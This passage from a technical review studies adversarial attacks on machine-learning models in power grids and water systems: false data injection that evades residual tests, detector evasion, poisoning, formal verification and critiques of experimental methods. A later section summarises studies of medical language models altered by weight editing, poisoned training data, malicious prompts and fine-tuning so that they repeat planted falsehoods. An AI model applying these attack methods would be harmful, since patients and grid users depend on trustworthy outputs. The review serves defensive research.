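This is the old residual. If the original readings raised no alarm, the false ones raise none either, however large *c* is.

For example, a grid might have two state variables, *x₁* and *x₂*, and three meters that measure *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₁* − *x₂*. The true readings are (5, 3, 2). An attacker who wants the operator to believe that *x₁* is 6 changes them to (6, 3, 3). These readings fit the false state (6, 3) exactly, so the residual is 0.

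If the attacker changes only the first reading, to 6, no state fits all three. The best fit is *x₁* = 5⅔ and *x₂* = 3⅓, which differs from each reading by 1/3 and gives a squared residual of 1/3. Whether that triggers an alarm depends on the noise. If the meters typically err by 0.2, a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags any squared residual above about 0.15 and catches the attack. If they typically err by 0.5, the limit is about 0.96 and the test misses the attack. Even when the alarm is triggered, the operator cannot tell from the residuals which meter is wrong, because all three readings differ from the fit by the same amount.

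For an exact fit, the change to the first reading must equal the sum of the changes to the other two. An attacker cannot satisfy this condition by altering only one meter, but can by altering any two. Liu and colleagues proved that, in general, control of any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is always enough, which in this example is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. The operator can prevent such an attack by securing the first two meters, because the attacker can then alter only the third, and the condition forces that change to be zero. In general, securing *n* meters that would determine the state by themselves is enough.

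### What the attacker must know and reach

In a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, the theorem guarantees that an attack is possible with any 824 meters, but an attacker who can choose the meters needs only four. Liu and colleagues found such a set in about a tenth of a second on an ordinary PC, and four meters were also enough in their test grids of 9, 14, 30 and 118 buses. So few are needed because most buses have few neighbours. If a bus is connected by a single line, its voltage angle affects only the power entering the grid at each end of the line and the flow measured at each end, so the attacker has to change four readings.

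Attackers who cannot choose which meters to compromise do worse. When they controlled a random 30% of the meters, an attack was possible in about 60% of the trials on the 300-bus grid and 10% on the 118-bus grid. Targeting a particular state variable also requires more meters, usually up to 10 and at worst 27, and falsifying ten variables at once took between 55 and 140. All these results come from simulations with published grid data, which tested whether a suitable attack vector *a* exists but not how hard it is to break into the meters or their communication links.

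The attacker must also know *H*. Liu and colleagues say that power companies guard this information, but they cite a commercial map of North American power lines and satellite photographs as possible sources. An eavesdropper may not need these sources, because recorded readings can reveal the fixed relationships in a grid, as they can in a plant. In the three-meter grid, for example, the first reading minus the other two is always close to zero.

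Liu and colleagues also assumed a linear model, which simplifies the physics of alternating current, and left the full model to later work. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), by a task force of power engineers, gives the corresponding attack. A nonlinear function *h* replaces *H*, and the attacker adds *h*(*x̂* + Δ) − *h*(*x̂*), where Δ is the desired error. The same cancellation follows. But this attacker needs to know more, because the nonlinear version depends on the current estimate *x̂*, whereas the vector *Hc* is the same at any hour. The attacker therefore has to follow the state of the grid and keep recalculating.

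Operators can also make the attacker's knowledge out of date with a moving-target defence, in which they vary the properties of some lines at unpredictable times and so change *H*. Suppose the operator of the three-meter grid alters the line so that the third meter reads 2(*x₁* − *x₂*). The true readings are now (5, 3, 4). An attacker who still adds (1, 0, 1) produces (6, 3, 5), which fits no state and leaves a squared residual of 1/9. That is a third of what the single-meter attack left, even though this change to the line is far larger than an operator would want to make, since such changes raise the cost of running the grid. An attack that raises both state variables by 1 still fits perfectly, because the third meter measures only their difference. The operator therefore has to change the right lines, and by enough that the residual from an attack stands out from the noise.

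### Adding a learned detector

This attack would work on a grid that had never used machine learning, because least squares is a formula rather than a learned model and *H* comes from engineering drawings. It still matters to machine learning because models that take the estimated state as input will work from a false one, and because utilities have begun to add learned detectors to try to catch what the residual test misses.

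With such a detector in place, the attacker must pass both tests. The false readings have to fit some physical state, and the detector *f* has to classify them as normal. One way to do this is to search over *c* instead of over the readings, looking for

*f*(*z* + *Hc*) = "normal".

Every candidate then passes the residual test automatically, and what remains is evasion within a narrower set.

Suppose the detector has learned that *x₁* rarely exceeds *x₂* by more than 2.5 at this time of day. The false readings (6, 3, 3) satisfy the physics but set off the detector. The attacker could raise both variables and send (6, 4, 2), which passes both tests, but this achieves nothing if the goal was to make the line measured by the third meter look overloaded. The attacker could instead send (5.5, 3, 2.5), which also passes both tests but has only half the effect.

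Zografopoulos and colleagues describe the same trade-off in larger systems. They compare how an image classifier and a grid detector respond to the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that shifts every input by the same amount in whichever direction misleads the model most. The success rate climbs quickly on images while the picture barely changes, but it stays low on grid readings, where the residual crosses the alarm threshold before the attack becomes effective.

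This offers limited reassurance, because the method ignores the physics. An attacker can get past both tests by starting from false data that already pass the residual test and adjusting them with a more careful optimisation. These adjustments alter the original attack. Researchers measure the alteration as the change of attack intensity, which is close to 1 when the attack keeps its intended effect. Higher success rates generally come with values further below 1, so a learned detector can limit the damage even when it fails to stop the attack.

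Zografopoulos and colleagues argue that an attacker who can study a fixed detector will eventually evade it. They favour extending the moving-target idea to the models by using a changing pool of detectors that vote. This defence depends on attacks transferring poorly, meaning that an attack that fools one detector in the pool usually fails against the others. How well attacks transfer has to be measured by experiment, and no number of failed attacks can prove that a successful one doesn't exist.

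### Searching every input for the worst output

Formal verification looks for the worst output that a trained model can produce from any input in a permitted set, including inputs nobody has tested. It tries to prove that no input in the set can produce a worse one.

For the pipe detector described earlier, we can work out by hand how large an alteration an attacker would need. The detector's error during the sabotage was 6 + *δ₁* − 2*δ₂*. If neither reading can change by more than *ε*, the error cannot fall below 6 − 3*ε*. The alarm sounds above 3, so no alteration smaller than 1 unit per sensor can silence it. Because an attacker needs only one alteration that works, it matters that this argument rules out all of the infinitely many below that limit.

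Neural networks are harder to analyse because they are not linear. Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. If every neuron is fixed as either on (passing on its input) or off (outputting 0), the network is a linear formula and easy to analyse. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off.

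Mixed-integer programming represents each neuron's status by a variable that must be 0 or 1 and hands the problem to a general optimisation program. For a network that gives an operating point one score for "safe", *y₁*, and another for "unsafe", *y₂*, the problem is to

minimise *y₁* − *y₂*, subject to |*xᵢ* − *x⁰ᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every input *i*,

where *x⁰* is a point that the network correctly calls safe. If the minimum is above 0, no input within *ε* of that point changes the answer. If it is below 0, the solver has found an input that does.

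Bound propagation is faster and less exact. It starts with the range of each input and calculates the range that each layer can produce. For example, a network might have two neurons, one computing ReLU(*x*) and the other ReLU(−*x*), and output their sum. For *x* between −1 and 1, each neuron's range is 0 to 1, so the calculated range of the output is 0 to 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the two neurons are never active together and the real maximum is 1. A verifier that has to prove the output stays below 1.5 would therefore report "unknown". It can then split the problem into *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0. In each half, one neuron outputs 0 and the calculated maximum is 1, which completes the proof. Modern tools combine better bounds with this kind of splitting, called branch and bound, and their running time depends mostly on how often they have to split.

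### Verification from 2017 to 2026

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied verification to a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, which took in the positions and speeds of two aircraft and advised whether to turn. The networks needed less than 3 megabytes in total and replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Developers of such systems had previously relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot prove how a system will behave in the situations between those simulated.

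Reluplex extended a standard method for linear problems so that it could handle ReLUs directly and split few of them into separate cases. It proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The proofs took almost eight hours in total. Another property took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the tool ran out of time on four more. After 11 hours on one network, it found an input for which the advice contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Running time rose steeply with the size of the permitted set. Around one test point, proving that small disturbances could not change the advice took 6 seconds, while disturbances ten times as large took four hours.

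Two years later, *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) brought the idea to power systems. Its networks judged whether a grid could survive the loss of a line, a check that operators would like to run on thousands of possible situations. For a 9-bus grid and a network of 150 neurons, mixed-integer programming needed 5.5 seconds on average to find the largest region around a point in which the network's answer stays the same. Setting 80% of the network's weights to zero and retraining cut this to 0.3 seconds and lowered accuracy only from 98.3% to 97.8%. For a 162-bus grid and 400 neurons, the solver had produced no result after 50 minutes with the full network, but took 22 seconds with the sparse one.

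Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis could also prove stronger guarantees when they required supply to match demand. On the 162-bus grid, the network should classify an operating point as unsafe whenever every generator's output is at most 66.2% of its range. Without the requirement, the solver could guarantee this only up to 59.4%. Adding it raised the figure to 65.2% because it excluded inputs that no real grid could produce. A verifier restricted in the same way to readings of the form *z* + *Hc* could in principle determine whether any physically consistent false data get past a learned detector.

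A small disturbance may move a grid across the real boundary between safe and unsafe, so a changed answer can be correct. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore checked each suspicious input with conventional software. In a 14-bus grid, lowering four generator settings by half a percentage point each changed a correct "safe" to a false "unsafe", although the neural network had scored 99.8% on its test data. On the 9-bus grid, they added 1,152 such examples to the training data. Retraining reduced ordinary errors from 2.2% to 0.5% and the share of test points with a genuine adversarial example within 10% from 2.9% to 0.9%.

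By 2025 the same research group had moved to networks that propose generator settings for grids of up to 793 buses. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) ran bound propagation during training and penalised the network for both its errors on examples and its worst possible violation of the grid's limits. The table gives the largest violation of a generator's power limit found in 5,000 test cases, followed by a proven upper bound on that violation for all permitted inputs. Both are given as multiples of the grid's reference power.

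| Grid | Ordinary training: worst test case | Ordinary training: proven ceiling | Training with penalty: worst test case | Training with penalty: proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The ceiling of 3,820 mostly reflects loose bounds rather than the network's behaviour. The penalty made the networks much easier to verify, and for 118 buses the true worst case must now lie between 1.48 and 2.32. For 793 buses the gap is wider, partly because the search stopped after 300 seconds. Operators can cap a generator setting that is too high, but they can't cap a voltage or the flow on a line. On the 57-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues proved that the penalised network never overloads a line. On the largest grid, they could only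 guarantee that voltages would not exceed their limits by more than 0.35 of the nominal value, which is too much for real use. The penalty also reduced the match between the network's solution and the actual demand at individual buses on that grid, from 89.5% to 84.9%.

An annual competition compares these tools. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven submitted tools in July 2026. The 2026 problems still included the aircraft networks, alongside networks for optimal power flow and for predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Giraud and colleagues used, won. One image network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The competition's transformers, the design behind language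 models, had two or three layers and classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. One difficulty is that many proofs assume exact numbers while computers round them, so an input very close to a boundary can count as a violation on one machine and not on another. The 2026 rules put counterexamples that miss by less than 0.0001 in a separate class. Verifiers are also programs and have bugs too. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

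### Attackers and defenders who respond to each other

The analyses so far fix the defence and then look for the best attack against it. In game theory, the attacker and the defender both choose, and each takes the other's options into account.

In the three-meter grid, an undetectable attack must alter at least two meters. Suppose the operator can send a crew to check one meter a day, and the crew always notices tampering with that meter. If the crew always checks the first meter, an attacker who knows this will alter the other two and never be caught. If the operator chooses the meter at random each day, with equal probability, the crew will catch an attack on any two meters two times out of three. No other schedule guarantees a better rate, because the attacker can also choose the pair at random. An attacker who gains *G* from success and loses *L* when caught will then attack only if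 *G*/3 is greater than 2*L*/3, which means *G* must be more than twice *L*.

Such a model adds a way to divide a limited budget among meters and a reason for defenders to be unpredictable, which is also the principle behind the moving-target defences. Its weakness is that an operator can estimate what a blackout would cost, but *G* and *L* depend on the attacker, and a foreign military unit and a criminal gang would value them very differently.

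### Where the guarantees end

Every proof relies on a model of the physical system, which may be wrong. Suppose a line's recorded properties are slightly out of date, and the third meter reads 1.1(*x₁* − *x₂*). Untampered readings of (5, 3, 2.2) then leave a squared residual of about 0.013. If many such errors accumulate across a large grid, the operator has to raise *τ* to avoid constant alarms, which also lets some careless attacks through. The aircraft proofs have a similar limit. Katz and colleagues established what the networks advise, but left for later whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision.

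A proof about an optimal-power-flow network also does not protect against falsified demand figures, which cause errors in both the network's output and the conventional check on a proposed schedule.

A guarantee also covers only the set of inputs that the verifier searched. Giraud and colleagues considered loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values, so demand on a very quiet night could fall outside that range. A simple program can detect this and hand the problem to a conventional solver. A subtler problem is that the set may not match the changes an attacker would make. Many proofs allow every input to change a little, but an intruder who controls four meters may change those four a great deal and leave the rest alone. Retraining also invalidates a proof, because it produces a different network, and industrial models may need retraining often.

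The language models that advise operators have billions of parameters, far more than the transformers that verifiers can handle today. A verifier also needs a precise description of the permitted inputs and the forbidden outputs. For a pressure reading, this description can be a range of numbers. Nobody has written an equivalent for a maintenance note, where a false remark about a sensor's calibration may look exactly like a true one.

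## Experiments on recorded and simulated data

When a model is too large to verify, or nobody can describe its permitted inputs precisely, researchers attack it and count how often the attacks succeed. Most of these experiments use past readings or similar data from a simulator rather than a real plant, so they are cheap, safe and easy to repeat.

### The usual design

Researchers split a dataset, train a model on one part and measure its performance on the other, the test set. They then alter the test records to simulate evasion, or the training records to simulate poisoning, and measure performance again. The drop in performance is the attack's effect. Many researchers then add a defence and measure a third time.

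The simplest score is accuracy, the share of records that the model classifies correctly. Studies of detectors often use the F1 score instead, which combines the recall *R*, the share of attacks the detector catches, with the precision *P*, the share of its alarms that are real:

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A detector that catches 80 of 100 attacks and also raises 20 false alarms has recall, precision and F1 of 0.8. If an attacker disguises half of those 80 attacks so that the detector misses them, recall falls to 0.4, precision to 0.67 and F1 to 0.5.

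The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds altered records with their correct labels to the training data. In its full form, training has to

choose *θ* to minimise the average of max *L(f(x + δ), y)*,

where *f* is the model with parameters *θ*, *y* is the correct label, *L* is the training loss and the maximum covers every alteration *δ* up to a chosen size. The worst alteration changes whenever the parameters do, so the training program has to keep searching for it, which is slow. A common shortcut is to compute the altered records once, against the original model, and retrain on those.

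The pipe detector shows the weakness of the shortcut. The intruder avoided an alarm by lowering the pressure reading from 20 to 17, which reduced the error to the threshold of 3. Retraining on that record might lower the threshold to 2.5. The detector would then catch the recorded attack every time, and a study that tested it only on that record would report complete success. But the intruder could avoid the alarm again by lowering the reading another half unit, to 16.5. A fair test must therefore recompute the attack against the retrained model.

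### Intrusion detectors

An early and often-cited experiment of this kind used data from a small power system that Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built for research. The system had two generators and four relays, each controlling a circuit breaker. The data contained 55,663 malicious records and 22,714 benign ones, each with 128 values, mostly voltages and currents. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) trained a J48 decision tree and a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, to tell malicious records from benign ones.

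Their gray-box attacker had the full dataset and a list of the values the detector used, but did not know how the detector itself worked. The attacker trained a neural network as a substitute for the detector and attacked it with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). JSMA calculates how strongly the output responds to each input, changes the few most influential inputs, and repeats until the classification changes. Two settings control how many inputs it changes and by how much.

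The 2020 preprint reported that the two classifiers lost 16 and 20 percentage points, and these figures are still repeated. They do not match the preprint's test scores, in which the random forest's F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.57. The journal version, published by Anthi, Williams and colleagues in 2021 under the same title, gives losses of 6 and 11 points.

Even the corrected figures measure the danger poorly, because they average the scores for malicious and benign records, and the attacker altered only the malicious ones. The journal version's more informative counts show that each classifier caught a little over half of the malicious records before the attack. Under the most damaging settings, one caught about a third and the other little more than a quarter.

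The counts also show that these detectors were unusable even before the attack, since they flagged about 40% of the benign records. The random forest scored 0.94 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing, but only 0.61 on the separate test set. This 33-point drop is much larger than the 6-point drop caused by the attack. A random split of one dataset should give similar scores on both parts, so the training and test sets were probably prepared differently.

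Choosing the settings was also harder for the attacker than the headline result implies. Many settings raised the random forest's score, apparently because the alterations made malicious records easier to recognise. Anthi and colleagues found the setting that most damaged the classifiers' performance by trying a range of them on the real classifiers, which their attacker could not have done without access to the detector's output.

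For the defence, they added a tenth of the altered records from the most damaging setting to the training data. The random forest then improved at every other setting, and J48 clearly improved at about 30% of them. The best scores were 0.76 and 0.80, well above the classifiers' scores with no attacker. These results are suspicious because the added records were altered copies of records in the test set, and some settings barely change a record (in one example, a value moved from 0.7645 to 0.7650). The classifiers were therefore retrained on near-copies of some test records, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

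Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, simulated a plant that chlorinates drinking water, with hot water standing in for chlorine and software imitating a Siemens controller. They ran the plant through a week of simulated demand while attacking its sensors, pumps and controller memory, and used 120,000 of the resulting 3.1 million records. Each record gave the temperature, tank level, cold-water flow and voltage at the cold-water pump. The detectors were "supervised", meaning they learned from examples labelled as attacks as well as from normal operation.

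In the poisoning experiments, the attacker flipped labels, changing "attack" to "normal" and vice versa. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, missed only 12 of 11,993 attacks when trained on clean data. Flipping labels at random did little harm until about half of them were wrong. Beyond that point the classifier learned the labels in reverse, and it missed every attack in the case for which the paper gives counts. Targeted flipping, which starts with the records furthest from the model's dividing line, did damage at lower percentages. It mostly caused missed attacks, with logistic regression missing 9,683. The results at low percentages matter most, because an attacker who can rewrite a large part of a plant's labels already has fairly deep access to its systems.

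Moradpoor and colleagues used JSMA and the fast gradient sign method for evasion. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen attack record a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. A small neural network's AUC fell from 0.99 to about 0.74 under the gradient method and 0.72 under JSMA. Logistic regression's fell from 0.76 to 0.42 under the gradient method and 0.70 under JSMA.

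The gradient attack altered sensor readings by 5% to 30% of each sensor's full range. At the upper end, an operator or a fixed alarm limit could easily catch the jump in the reported tank level. The experiment also did not require the four altered values to be physically possible together. Moradpoor and colleagues left defences to later work.

Many industrial detectors learn only from normal operation, and an attacker can poison the data used to retrain them. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), by Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, covers this kind of attack. Moradpoor and colleagues summarise work on the same problem in which researchers devised two algorithms for poisoning neural-network detectors in water treatment. Both algorithms worked on artificial data and on recordings from SWaT, a small working treatment plant built for research. Such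 recordings provide realistic readings, but the attacker still edits a file rather than a live signal.

### From a false weather report to a failed restoration

A missed alarm causes harm only if something else goes wrong, whereas a bad forecast directly affects a plan. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) traces the effects of bad forecasts through to a local grid's recovery from a blackout. During this recovery, operators reconnect customers in stages and need to know how much power each stage will draw.

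Demand after a blackout is unusual because heaters and refrigerators all start at once. Chao and colleagues model it as

*P(t)* = *P₀*(1 + *a*e^(−(*t* − *t₀*)/*τ*)),

where *P₀* is normal demand, *t₀* is the moment of reconnection, *a* is the size of the surge and *τ* is how long it takes to fade. For homes reconnected in the morning, *a* is 1.33 and *τ* is 11.5 minutes. Demand therefore starts at 2.33 times its normal level and is still about 1.5 times normal after 11.5 minutes.

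The two forecasters were neural networks that took the previous 72 hours of load and weather as input. The attacker could change only the weather data, which often comes from outside companies over the internet. At four values per hour, the input contained 288 weather values, and the attack changes only the few that influence the forecast most. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute this influence directly, while one who can only query the forecaster has to estimate it with two queries per value, or 576 for each round of the attack.

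Changing the 10 most influential numbers raised the forecasting error more than a standard attack did, by a factor of 2.4 on average for one network and 3.4 for the other. Chao and colleagues passed the false forecasts to a planning program and then tested its plans against the true demand. They used a simulated local grid with 123 buses, which the plan divided into four microgrids, small grids that can run independently.

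| Microgrid | Fewest altered weather values that caused a failure | Stage that failed | Share of load left without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81.0% |

The forecasting errors behind these failures were tiny. In a run with eight altered values, the plan for microgrid 4 expected a load of 2,822 kW at the second stage, and the true load was 2,844 kW, a difference of less than 1%. An error of 21 kW at the first stage did no harm, because the inverters that keep the microgrid's frequency steady could then take up any load within their capacity. After that stage, a limit applied to how much load they could add in one step, and the extra 22 kW pushed the step over it. The false forecast did not change the order in which the plan closed the switches, so an operator looking at that sequence would have seen nothing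 odd.

The result also shows that the plan was brittle. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecaster was accurate when nobody attacked it, but even without an attack, a forecast can easily be wrong by 1%, particularly after a blackout. If a 22 kW error makes restoration fail, ordinary errors would often do the same. A comparison with random errors of equal size would have shown how much the attacker added. A real crew might also notice the extra load and reconnect fewer customers. Chao and colleagues suggest keeping more reserve and letting other generators carry more of the early load so that the frequency-setting inverters have room to respond. These remedies would help against both attacks and ordinary errors, but they did not test how well the remedies work.

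### Poisoned optimisers

Neural networks that propose generator settings learn from solved cases. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) points out that researchers commonly generate these cases in one software package and transfer the files to another for training. An attacker could alter the files during the transfer.

One experiment compared three designs on a simplified model of a 200-bus grid. The penalty design adds a penalty to the training loss for each broken limit, which discourages violations but does not rule them out. The repair design, DC3, predicts some of the values, calculates the rest from the grid's equations and then takes a few correcting steps towards the permitted region. The mapping design, LOOP-LC, converts the network's output into a point inside the permitted region, so the result cannot break a limit.

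The attacker knew the dataset and roughly how the network was built, and altered the demand figures in the training data by up to 75%. The cost error in the table is the average gap between the network's cost and the true minimum, as a share of that minimum. The violation is the average distance from the permitted region, in the model's units.

| Design | Cost error, clean | Cost error, poisoned | Violation, clean | Violation, poisoned |
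|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 29.95 |
| Repair (DC3) | 2% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.26 |
| Mapping (LOOP-LC) | 4% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

The repair design was the most accurate on clean data and the worst after poisoning, so a utility that chose its optimiser by ordinary test results would have picked the one of the three most vulnerable to poisoning. The mapping design kept its guarantee because its last step depends on the grid's equations rather than on anything learned from the poisoned data. Its cost error still almost tripled, which might be enough for an attacker who wanted to raise costs without being noticed.

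An alteration of 75% is very large, though Agah and colleagues considered it hard to spot because most of the figures in their data were small numbers. Their simplified grid has no losses, so total generation must equal total demand in every solved case. If the attacker alters the demands but not the generator settings, a short script that compares the two totals would find the tampering. The dataset was also small, with 200 cases.

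A cleverer attacker might do similar damage with smaller changes. Agah and colleagues adapted an evasion method that follows the gradient of an existing model, and did not solve the full two-level problem of poisoning. The experiment therefore compares the three designs under one crude attack, and the large gap between them is more informative than the exact figures.

### Voltage stability

After a short circuit, grid voltages either recover within seconds or collapse. Fully simulating the outcome takes too long, so researchers train neural networks to predict it from roughly the first tenth of a second of readings. If the prediction is "unstable", the control system takes emergency measures, which can include disconnecting customers. A false "stable" could allow a collapse, and a false "unstable" could cause an unnecessary outage.

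Two papers from 2025 that share some authors tested such networks on the same simulated 39-bus grid. Both report accuracy of around 95% under attack after adversarial training, but their test procedures leave doubt about what the defence achieved.

In *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems*, Li, Zhang and Li (2025) simulated 3,400 cases and used a generative network to expand them to 12,000. They combined small gradient-based alterations with simulated denial-of-service attacks, which disrupt the flow of data. After adversarial training, their model was right in 96.66% of cases under a white-box attack and 94.13% under a black-box attack that used a substitute model.

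The black-box attack should not have done more damage than the white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a properly conducted white-box attack should be at least as harmful. Probably the two figures come from models trained on different attacks, and training on white-box examples gave better protection. Random noise was also surprisingly harmful. The model scored 99.32% on clean readings, 92.49% with noise about 1% the size of the signal, and 85.28% with noise of about 3%. Faulty instruments could therefore cause more errors than the attacker did, which suggests that the model learned to resist one particular pattern of alteration rather than disturbances in general.

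*QSTAformer* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests a transformer that includes a small simulated quantum circuit. The attacker used three methods to alter voltage readings by 1% to 5% of the nominal voltage. Without a defence, one method reduced accuracy to about 20% when the attacker had partial knowledge, and the other two eventually made the model wrong almost every time. After adversarial training, accuracy stayed above 95% under all three methods.

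But Li, Ma and colleagues mixed the altered records with the clean ones before dividing them into training and test sets. The model was therefore tested on the same three attacks it had been trained on, all computed in advance. The researchers did not run new attacks against the retrained model, which would have exposed the weakness in the pipe example.

Of the 2,040 simulated cases, 1,150 were neither clearly stable nor clearly unstable. A clustering algorithm labelled these, and a generative network expanded the set to 10,000. The model's accuracy on clean data was 63.89% with neither step and 99.91% with both. Some of that gain may be real learning, but the same steps also affected the test set. A high score therefore partly reflects how often the model's outputs match the clustering algorithm's labels on cases that engineers would find ambiguous.

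### Medical language models

A false sentence from a medical assistant is harder to check than a wrong number from a stability model, which can be compared with a simulation. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers inserted chosen medical falsehoods into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, and tested the method on 1,025 false statements. The model repeated the false information in its answers, but its performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same, so a hospital that tested it on a standard set of questions would probably not detect the attack.

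Changing 1.1% of the weights in a model with 6 billion weights still means changing 66 million numbers. The attacker must also be able to rewrite the finished model, so this attack tampers with the model rather than poisoning its training data. The attacker would most plausibly work through the supply chain, by downloading a popular model, altering it and republishing it.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* examines the poisoning of training data, using breast cancer as its case. It notes that clinical researchers often build on models that others have trained and shared, and that much of the original training text comes from public sources, where an attacker could plant false material. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers two other kinds of attack, malicious instructions in the prompt and fine-tuning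 that subtly changes a model's behaviour. Testing a model's answers cannot measure whether a doctor or pharmacist would act on a planted falsehood, which affects whether it injures a patient.

### How far the results can be trusted

The table compares the power and water studies on three points that determine how much their results say about a real installation.

| Study | Outcome measured | Attacker's knowledge | What the defence faced |
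|---|---|---|---|
| Anthi and colleagues | Classification scores | The data, but not the model | The same method at other settings |
| Moradpoor and colleagues | Classification scores | Training labels, or the model and its inputs | No defence tested |
| Chao and colleagues | Load left without power | Everything, or only answers to queries | No defence tested |
| Agah and colleagues | Cost and broken grid limits | The data and roughly the model | No defence tested, but three designs compared |
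| Li, Zhang and Li | Accuracy | Everything, or a substitute model | The kind of attack used in training |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | Accuracy | Everything, or part of it | The three attacks used in training |

Only Chao and colleagues measured the result that customers would notice. A forecasting error under 1% left most of one microgrid without power, while wrong forecasts for another caused no outage. Lost accuracy can therefore overstate or understate the harm. Agah and colleagues came close by examining overloaded lines, which are a physical problem, but they did not simulate how the protective equipment would respond. The other four studies do not show what a missed alarm or a wrong prediction would lead to.

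Generous assumptions about the attacker's knowledge are reasonable in a worst-case test, but misleading when a paper presents the result as likely. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) add in their review, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, that an attack on a power-system model must evade both the operator and the installed detectors, whereas an attack on an image has to deceive only a human eye. None of the six studies tested its attack against a complete set of existing alarms. Chao and colleagues kept the number of altered values small to make detection less likely, but they did not run a detector to check.

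The mix of records in the test set can also make a detector look better than it is. Malicious records made up more than a quarter of the test set in the power-system study and about half in the water study, whereas a real plant may go years without an attack. The random forest wrongly flagged 38% of benign records, so at one record a minute it would raise about 550 false alarms a day.

The data come from few sources, and some are old. The power-system records date from 2015 or earlier, and the building loads used in the restoration study date from 2014, before much of today's rooftop solar and electric-car charging. Moradpoor and colleagues note that most security research on water systems relies on two testbeds, and they built their own simulator because neither records energy use. When many groups tune their methods on the same few datasets, some of the apparent progress may be specific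 to those datasets. New simulators avoid this problem, but their simulated sensors have only the faults that the programmers thought to include.

Information can also leak from the test set into the training set. Both voltage-stability papers expanded their data with a generative network before splitting it, so an artificial case in the training set may closely resemble a real one in the test set. A random split can also cause leakage, because readings taken a second apart in a plant are nearly identical and many such pairs are divided between the two sets. An easy remedy is to split the data first, preferably by date, and only then generate new records or attacks.

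None of the studies that tested a defence let the attacker respond to it. Computing the attack again on the retrained model would usually take a few more hours on the same computer, and it is the only one of these improvements that needs no new data. Even if the new attack failed, that would not prove that the defence stops other attacks. Among the methods tested here, only Agah and colleagues' mapping design protects against broken limits through the way it is built, so that protection does not depend on which attack the researchers tried.

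## Experiments on physical testbeds and real equipment

Physical experiments test whether an attack still works when new readings keep arriving while the attacker is still calculating, and when every alteration has to reach the model through a cable, a network or a camera lens. An attacker who works on a recorded dataset can take as long as necessary and change any number in the file.

Noise is one difficulty, because an alteration that leaves a detector's error just under its threshold in a file may push it over the threshold when a real sensor fluctuates. A camera also captures a distant road sign with only a few pixels, so the fine details of a printed pattern disappear. Many plants have safety interlocks, devices that stop a machine when it passes a fixed limit, whatever the control software commands. Researchers must also gain access to the equipment themselves, or simulate that step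 and report that they did.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2021), Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues give such difficulties as one reason why so much research on attacks concerns images. For example, changing a single byte of a malicious program may make it crash.

### Hiding sabotage in a water network

Erba and colleagues tested their attacks on simulated data, on recordings from a working testbed and finally on the testbed itself. The simulated data came from BATADAL, a competition held in 2016 and 2017 for software that detects attacks on water networks. They contain readings from 43 sensors every 15 minutes, covering a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The testbed, WADI, is a small water distribution network at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, with two raw-water tanks, two elevated reservoirs and six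 consumer tanks. The WADI recordings contain readings from 82 sensors every second, covering 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks.

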